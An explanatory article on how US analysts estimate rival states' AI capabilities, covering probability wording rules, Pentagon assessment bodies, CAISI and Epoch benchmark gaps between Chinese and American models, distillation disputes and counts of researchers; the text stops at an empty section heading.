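# Assessing foreign adversaries' AI capabilities from talent, computing power and leadership intentions

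## What an assessment of a rival's AI must answer, and who makes it

An assessment of a foreign state's artificial intelligence (AI) is an outsider's estimate of how good that state's AI systems are, how fast they are improving and what its leaders want from them. Intelligence agencies have long made such estimates about missiles and nuclear weapons. AI became a more pressing subject after January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that worked through problems step by step nearly as well as the best American systems did then. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the Pentagon a year later that DeepSeek "caught much of our national security community by surprise" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Congress could now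 cite a specific failure, whether it came from missing information or from a poor reading of what was already public.

### What outsiders can see

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust bit by bit during training until the model gives good answers. Building one takes skilled people, compute, data and methods. Researchers and engineers design the model and run the training. Compute is the computing power available for training and running models, and it comes from AI chips, specialised processors that run by the thousand in data centres. Data is the text, code, images and worked problems that the model learns from. Methods include how to arrange the calculation, which data to use in what order, and how to get more out of each chip.

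Outsiders can track a country's AI researchers and chips far more easily than its data and training methods. Researchers sign papers, change employers and list their degrees online. AI chips come from a handful of factories, appear in customs and company records, and sit in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a town. A training method, by contrast, can fit in a document. If a company keeps it secret, satellite images won't reveal it, and if the company publishes it, every competitor gets it at once, so it no longer distinguishes one country from another. Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on a Senate defence subcommittee, similarly focused on people and chips at a hearing in May 2026, when she said she expected the race with China to come down to "people, chips, and power", meaning energy (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*,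 2026).

However, analysts can't infer a model's capabilities directly from these inputs. Better methods let a laboratory train an equally good model on fewer chips, and a badly run laboratory can waste a great many. A chip count therefore gives a range of possible models, often a wide one. Testing a finished model narrows the range, but only after the model is released, which is too late to prevent surprise.

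A data centre that can train a customer-service chatbot can also train a model that searches for flaws in other people's software, and the building looks the same from above either way. Analysts therefore have to read a government's plans, speeches, budgets and purchases to learn which kind of model its leaders want.

### Capability, intention and use

Capability is what a state could do with its AI, and intention is what its leaders mean to do with it. Military planners have long argued for watching capability first, because leaders can change their plans overnight while a chip factory takes years to build. That argument works less well for AI than for tanks, because so much of AI has both civilian and military uses that an analyst who looked only at capability would have to treat every country with a strong software industry as a threat.

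A country's AI capability includes the quality of its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), how widely its companies, offices and households use AI of any quality, and what its armed forces have working in the field. These can differ widely within one country, though people often confuse them. American companies had been selling leading models for years when the Pentagon launched its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Slotkin's subcommittee that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used the tools within a few months, up from 80,000 before. Use grew mainly because the department had started handing out the tools, rather than because of the quality of American frontier models.

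A claim about "Chinese AI" needs to specify whether it concerns the most capable models, the adoption of AI or military systems. Slotkin was plainly talking about the race to the most capable AI when she put the Chinese "about 6 to 12 months behind us." The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, in passages quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), credits China with driving the adoption of AI at scale, at home and abroad, through its talent, datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. A country can trail in models while leading in use, and either claim could be true whether the Chinese army's own systems were poor or very good.

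### Indicators, probability and confidence

Analysts test hypotheses about a rival's AI using indicators, which are observable things, such as chip imports, whose changes make a hypothesis more or less likely. An indicator's usefulness depends on how much more often it appears when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put the odds that a remote site contains a secret AI data centre at 1 to 20, then spot a new high-voltage line there. If 80% of such centres would need a line like that, but 40% of ordinary industrial sites also have one, the sighting doubles the odds to 1 to 10. The probability rises only from about 5% to about 9%, even though the line might look like strong evidence in a photograph.

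US intelligence agencies have a house rule for writing down such results. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its present form in 2015, sets standards for analysis across the agencies. Among other things it ties words of probability to numbers, so that "likely" means roughly the same on every desk:

| Term | Accepted alternative | Probability |
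|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Probability is the chance that an event happens or a statement is true. Confidence is a separate rating, usually high, moderate or low, of how well supported the judgement is, based on the number and reliability of the sources and the soundness of the reasoning that connects them. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might judge a hidden project likely, but with low confidence, if the only evidence is one informant's plausible story. The directive forbids writers to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in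 the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, a minister who reads "We have high confidence that China will probably catch up" has to guess which phrase expresses the uncertainty.

Measured against this standard, Slotkin's figure lacks a probability and a confidence level. She had recently attended a classified briefing on the AI race, and she introduced the number with "As I understand it". She also didn't define "behind", which could refer to the best model on sale, the best model inside a company or the average of several tests. An analyst following the directive might write: "China's best released model is likely to trail the best American one by six to twelve months. Our confidence is moderate, because we can test released models but not unreleased ones." A government could use that estimate for planning. The directive also asks analysts to name, where they can, the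 indicators that would change their uncertainty, so that intelligence collectors know what to look for next.

### Who has the task in Washington

Congress gave the Pentagon part of the job of assessing rivals' AI. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds proposed a steering committee on artificial general intelligence in the U.S. Senate bill *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). A version of the idea became section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence law, enacted in December 2025. The section, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The other members include the deputy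 heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer. Of the posts Congress named, only the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security deals mainly with intelligence, and the law does not guarantee the CIA a seat.

Most of the committee's six duties concern the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI, but two concern rivals. The members must assess the "technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectories" of adversaries' AI (what those states can build, how they use it and how they plan to fight with it), including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They must also analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop options against it. Congress did not define AGI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, noted that an earlier draft had described it as systems with the potential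 to equal or surpass human intelligence in most cognitive tasks. Without a shared definition, two offices could look at the same Chinese laboratory, give opposite answers on whether it is pursuing AGI, and both be right by their own definitions.

The committee must meet at least once a quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. It dissolves at the end of 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, noted that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, and that busy principals may delegate the work to subordinates who write only enough to meet the legal requirement. They found no public sign, as of 30 June 2026, that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met, and no announcement has surfaced since. This proves little, because Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce either step. But until the report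 arrives, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is doing its work.

In a letter of 3 March 2026 to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), Senator Banks suggested six areas of work and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. He asked which Chinese companies, scientists and compute providers matter most, and how large the department currently estimates the gap to be in model performance and total training compute. He asked how Chinese scientists and officials think about AGI and how closely their beliefs resemble those of their American counterparts. He also asked whether AI that does AI research could give one side a lasting lead, whether Chinese leaders are aiming for that, and how anyone would notice if they were close. He wanted to know how well the United States could detect secret data centres, and suggested power, cooling,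 chip flows and construction patterns as possible indicators. The remaining two areas were Chinese developers' security practices and how China might sabotage American AI development.

The letter is better than most such lists because Banks also asked how good the answers are. He asked how well the department can predict a Chinese model's abilities before its release, and what further information it would need to estimate the gap more precisely. An agency that had asked itself these questions in 2024 might still have missed DeepSeek, but it would have had some idea of how wrong its estimates could be.

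Banks conceded that several of his questions would need the intelligence agencies, and their orders came from the President. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), most of which is about getting AI into American agencies faster. Section 4(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies, to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten national security, economic security or competitiveness. This covers chips, data and finished models, as well as foreign uses of AI and foreign AI policy. The Secretary of State is to work out how to share the findings with allies. Neighbouring paragraphs set deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but 4(e) sets no deadline and doesn't require a report to Congress. A classified annex, due within 90 days of the memorandum,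 may contain the missing detail. Tulsi Gabbard was director when she presented the threat assessment in March, but by October Jay Clayton held the post, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

That threat assessment is the only regular publication in which the agencies give their view of foreign AI. The 2026 edition, released on 18 March, names China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and, as Defense One observed, discusses AI at far greater length than the 2024 and 2025 editions. In the 2025 edition, the agencies assessed China's intentions, judging that it had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. These statements show the agencies' overall view, but they are too general to be much help to an official who must decide whether to tighten a particular control on chips.

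Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina has proposed something closer to that official's needs. His amendment to the 2027 defence bill, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create a permanent analytical cell under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to monitor the progress of China and other designated adversaries towards AGI and advanced military AI. In the June text, the cell would:

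- produce classified assessments at least once a year, covering uses such as autonomous weapons, command and control, and cyber operations
- keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes, their key people, their suppliers and their expected timelines
- judge how well American technology controls are working and recommend changes
- look for weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems that the United States could exploit.

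Its staff would have to include experts on China's military modernisation, AI and intelligence analysis. Section 1535 does not define AGI, but Harrigan's text defines it as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offence, weapons-related science and self-improvement. The department would maintain graded tiers of AGI to guide what the agencies collect.

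I would be a mistake to read the cell as a neutral referee.

The same staff would judge whether technology controls work, recommend new ones and devise countermeasures, which gives them a stake in their own findings. Directive 203's rules on objectivity apply to the intelligence agencies, and the AI office is not one of them. The office's main job is also to spread AI through the American forces. Military AI reported in *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) that the Pentagon renamed it in November 2026 without changing its mission.

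The House adopted the amendment. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a running list of floor action, records it as number 153, in a package that members approved by voice vote, so there is no count of supporters. The list gives only a one-line summary, and the adopted wording may differ from the June text. The House passed the whole bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the version agreed by negotiators from both chambers. Harrigan had placed his section at the end of subtitle B of title II. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), that subtitle covers sections 211 to 238 and does not include it. The cell may still be elsewhere in the bill. Negotiators often move provisions, and the steering committee itself is in a much later title of the 2026 act.

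### Which states count as adversaries

"Foreign adversary" has a legal meaning in US technology rules. Under a 2019 executive order, the Secretary of Commerce decides which foreign governments and persons have shown a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct harmful to American security, and lists them in the department's regulations. At the start of 2026 the list, which the secretary can revise, named China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the regime of the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. Congress uses a shorter list of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia in defence procurement law, and reused it in the 2024 law on TikTok. Neither list measures skill in AI. The Commerce Department's list includes Cuba, which has no frontier model, and both lists omit several countries with large data centres.

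Most public evidence concerns China, partly because China is the only listed state whose companies build models near the frontier. American export controls on chips, which forbid sending them abroad without a licence, have also produced years of filings, court cases and research about Chinese buyers. The 2025 threat assessment focused on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones, which is better evidence of how Russia's military uses AI than of how good Russian models are.

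Assessments also depend on which states analysts choose to study. All six of Banks's areas are about China, and Harrigan's database would cover only Chinese programmes. A state that nobody studies will look weak even if it isn't. For China, outsiders have firmer evidence than written assessments, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open-weight releases, which anyone can download, run and test.

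## Measuring the rival's released models

Analysts start with these models because a tested model gives them a baseline for checking weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst estimates from chip imports that the best model a Chinese company could train would be a year behind the American frontier, and the company then releases one that tests at six months behind. The company may have more chips than the import figures showed, use them better, or have learned from somebody else's model. Each explanation gives the analyst something different to look for next. Without the test, the wrong estimate might have stood for years.

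The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is mainly responsible for this testing in the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish its findings. Its best-known results are capability gaps expressed in months, but a single number doesn't show all the choices involved in calculating it.

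### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. No single benchmark is enough to compare countries, because a model can be strong in mathematics and weak in programming, and because a benchmark stops separating good models once they all score close to 100%. Testers therefore combine scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

CAISI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam question is at the same time. Here the students are AI models. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

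p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the test results. CAISI sets the scale so that 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of success. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored it at 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success are higher by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where the DeepSeek model has an even chance.

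To express the gap in months, the tester finds the date when the leading country first had a model with the rival's score. But scores jump from one release to the next, so the rival's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, described three ways to handle this. The tester can match the rival's score to the next model above, which makes the gap look short, or to the next model below, which makes it look long. The tester can also draw trend lines through both countries' best models and measure the distance between the lines, as CAISI does. Trend lines smooth out the jumps, but they can also hide a real break in the trend for some time.

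Each of these gaps is the age of the American model that the rival has just matched. How long the rival will need to match today's best American model has to be forecast separately. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about five months behind by the first measure, but expected Chinese models to take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected users in April. An official who asks how long a lead will last needs the forecast, but usually gets the backward-looking figure.

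The research organisation Epoch AI similarly combines many benchmarks in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, so that models from different years can share one scale. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and found an average gap of four months, or 8 points. The best open-weight models in that data were Chinese, so this is a fair but inexact stand-in for the gap between the countries.

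Those two figures for 2026 seem inconsistent. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress. One likely reason for the difference is that matching a score to the first closed model at or above it shortens the gap. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, 151.6 points with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of progress at the same rate. Some of that uncertainty probably shifts every model's score in the same direction, so the gap between two models is better known than either score, but a difference of one month is too small to treat as a finding.

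### What CAISI found

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks (such as breaking into a computer system), where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The results supported the claim about DeepSeek better than the claim of American dominance, because CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company.

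Kimi K2 Thinking came out five weeks later. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Most of the scores fit that description, but the success rate on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. On Cybench, another cyber test, it stayed at 40%. GPT-5 scored 65.6% on CVE-Bench and 73.5% on Cybench. CAISI reused the American models from its September comparison, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by the time it published on 12 December. Kimi would have looked further behind against the newest American models.

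Unlike in those two evaluations, CAISI gave a gap in months in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. That gap is within the six to twelve months that Senator Slotkin gave later in May.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
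|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
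| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's own report, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose, showed V4 Pro performing as well as American models released only two months earlier. The model's estimated lag was therefore either two or eight months, depending on who chose the tests.

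CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, evaluated a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released on 16 June. CAISI matched the model's overall capability to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025, and its cyber capability to Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February 2026. Part of the fall in the estimated overall gap, from eight months in May to six in July, could come from changes in the tests rather than from China catching up, because the July score table leaves out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and includes a new cyber benchmark.

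### Objections to CAISI's method

Outsiders can't check some of the tests. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used are also non-public. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since developers train on internet text that ends up including public benchmarks, and a model can then score well from memory. But secrecy means a Chinese company has to take the American government's word for a result that embarrasses it. The ARC-AGI-2 results help because an outside foundation made the test and they show the same pattern as PortBench.

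A sceptic could also object that CAISI picked tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and didn't select by results, but that doesn't address how much each test counts. CAISI weights each domain equally, and in May two of the five domains had only one benchmark each. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each got a fifth of the total weight and PortBench got a tenth, so half the weight was on the three tests, out of nine, where V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 most. (CAISI also estimated the CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset of the tasks.) The weighting is defensible, since the mathematics tests now barely distinguish the models, but a different reasonable weighting would have given a different number of months.

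CAISI also tested American models in versions the public can't use. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, it ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their outer safeguards off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This is the right way to compare what each country's developers can build, but it overstates the American capabilities available to an ordinary hacker, who can download GLM-5.2 but can't get the unguarded versions of the American models.

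The results also depend on whether the testers got the best out of the Chinese models. CAISI ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out mistakes in the set-up. Even so, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs its own cyber tests, says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 is at the low end of that range, which is some reassurance that the American agency isn't exaggerating the lead.

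### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap to within "weeks". Moonshot reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model, on 12.

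The analyst scaling01 found that 24 of those 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent (carrying out tasks with software tools). None tested cyber skills or biology, and few tested serious mathematics. The analyst also calculated the gap on two indexes that combine results from many benchmarks. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, based on preliminary scores. The first index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming tasks, where Kimi K3 is strong. The second includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that was seven months old.

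CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested only Kimi K3's cyber skills, partly because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can produce working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. It couldn't run code of its own choosing on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the comparison was with unnamed American models averaging 76.2%. Readers therefore can't tell how old those models were, so they can't convert the gap into months. Kimi K3's overall cyber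 score also came from ExploitBench alone, which is why its error bar was wider than the others'.

Those results were soon out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the model scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33%.

The disagreement over Kimi K3 is typical. SPAR (2026), a research project with data on 447 models, found that the measured gap between the United States and China varies almost fivefold depending on the metric. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's index to find when the gap would vanish, and used that date in his half-joking title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. When he repeated the exercise on 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the average gap stayed flat at just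 under five months.

On 3 December, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap again in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He used a newer Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, and looked for the first day on which a closed model had matched each open one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. The gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it released the model, so an assessor who measures from the day people could first use the model would get 52 days.

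Percentages are a worse measure of the gap between two countries' models than months. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. A difference of 3% can be trivial or enormous depending on the test. V4 Pro was three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition and 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. The average gap across benchmarks also shrinks as the tests get too easy for everyone, whether or not the weaker side is catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point, warning against judging all past models by one set of benchmarks because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

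Task length avoids some of this because it has no ceiling. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted a trend to METR's data and put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. In that fit, the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

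Evidence from 2026 best supports an overall gap of roughly two to eight months between released models, with most broad measures at three to six months. The lower figures tend to come from everyday programming and agent work, and the higher ones from private tests and abstract reasoning.

### What released models leave out

Both sides have models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before selected customers got it, and the company never put it on general sale. Chinese companies hold things back too. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its hacking score from 90.5% to 81% in the released version. In that case, the released model understates what the company can build in the field that worries governments most. Outsiders may also have fewer models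 to test in future. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on China mentioned reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

None of these benchmarks covers military systems. A program that picks out submarines in sonar recordings would never appear on a public download site, and its quality would depend on recordings that only a navy has. A good general model makes such a program easier to build, but doesn't show that anyone has built it.

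A score also leaves out the cost of running the model, which limits how many copies a country can use. Chinese models are often cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found a smaller difference when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures are mostly based on list prices, which a company can set below cost. CAISI also ran the models on recent Nvidia chips, and a country short of such chips might be unable to run many copies at any price.

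A gap in months also doesn't show whether the rival's model is dangerous. The House committees argued that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind the American frontier" in cyber. They cited Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Yet Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the same model six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Both findings can be right, because the gap is about as long as before, but American models crossed a dangerous threshold in the spring, and a follower six months behind crosses it in the autumn.

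### When a good score is partly borrowed

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A laboratory sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and, where available, the worked reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts. Laboratories everywhere do this to some extent, often with their own larger models. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models on a large scale, against the owners' terms.

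In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). The House committees drew on the advisory and went further, writing that developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so not all of the borrowing is theft.

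Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats of sanctions "technological bullying", DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported in July. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that, in talks that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The two replies are compatible if the officials were denying theft rather than distillation itself. In the Reuters report, an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, told DW that Kimi K3 owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. But she compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests, which can give "really great test scores"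 without the learning behind them.

Where a model's skill came from makes no difference to the threat it poses now. The fact that GLM-5.3 learned from Claude does not make a bank under attack from it any safer. But the source of the skill matters a lot for predicting what comes next. A company that mainly copies should fall further behind when American companies withhold their best models or block its accounts, while one that mainly does its own research would slow down much less. An assessor who takes a copied score as proof of independent ability will overrate the rival's next model, and one who attributes every good score to copying will be surprised again, as with DeepSeek.

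The test results give inconclusive evidence about whether Kimi K3 was distilled from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as an explanation for its weak cyber results. This is plausible because American companies' safeguards block many answers about hacking, so a model trained on their models' outputs would learn less about it. But a model whose developer simply hadn't trained it for hacking would also do poorly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's jump in cyber results three months later fits that second explanation somewhat better, unless Moonshot had found a better model to distill from in the meantime. Kimi K3 also beat every American model at designing web pages in one public ranking, which is hard to achieve through distillation alone.

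A large difference between a company's published scores and its results on private tests isn't proof either. SPAR found that developers' own scores run about five percentage points above independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories. The best evidence would be how fast a Chinese company progressed after losing access to American models, but nobody has measured that cleanly. Until somebody does, an assessor can be fairly confident about what China's released models can do, but should have low confidence about how far their developers would get without American models. The people who build the models are better evidence of that, and many of them publish under their own names.

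## Counting researchers and tracking where they move

A Chinese laboratory's ability to keep improving without American models to learn from depends largely on its staff, so assessors try to find out who works there and where they trained. Counting researchers also gives a rough idea of how many ambitious projects a country can staff at once.

When researchers move, they take tacit know-how that papers leave out, such as which training runs failed and how to spot a failing run early. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quoted an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, on the effect of visa rules and security reviews that keep people at home: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Papers and open-weight models still cross the border. Governments also spend money and sacrifice goodwill to keep some people and attract others, which shows which skills they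 value.

### How analysts build a count

An analyst first chooses which researchers to count, usually everyone with a paper at NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions and publishes all its authors' names. Other analysts count everyone named on one company's papers, or use a staff list if they can get one.

The analyst then has to distinguish between researchers with the same name. Many Chinese researchers' names are identical when written in Latin letters, and if a database merges two of these people into one entry, it will show a false career history.

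Next, the analyst records each person's first degree, graduate school and employers. The think tank MacroPolo, which has since closed, set out its rules in *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. It used the country of the first degree as a proxy for the country of origin. For people with several employers, it used the email address on the paper to decide which one to count. It counted a researcher at Tencent's American office as working in the United States, but separately noted that the company's headquarters is in China. It counted Hong Kong as part of China.

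The arithmetic is then simple:

researchers at the end = researchers at the start + new graduates who stay + arrivals − departures − people who leave the field

Retention is the share of a starting group that is still in the country at a later date. Studies report different retention rates mostly because they choose different starting groups.

In an invented example, 300 leading researchers took their first degrees in country A, and 200 of them work at home and 100 in the United States in 2020. Over the next five years, 10 of the 100 return and 5 of the 200 leave for the United States. Another 60 graduates from country A enter the field, of whom 50 stay at home and 10 go to the United States. Country A now has 200 + 50 + 10 − 5 = 255 researchers at home. Of its net gain of 55, 50 are new graduates who stayed and 5 come from migration.

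Now suppose that a laboratory in country A hires 8 of the 10 returnees, and that three analysts ask how well the United States keeps researchers from country A:

| Population | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 who were in the United States in 2020 | Still there in 2025 | 90% |
| The laboratory's authors who once worked in the United States | Still there in 2025 | 0% |
| Everyone with a first degree from country A | Working in the United States | 33% in 2020, 29% in 2025 |

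All three results are correct, but the laboratory's authors can't be used to measure how well America retains researchers, because anyone who stayed in America doesn't work at the laboratory. Published studies of Chinese researchers differ in much the same way.

### What the conference counts found

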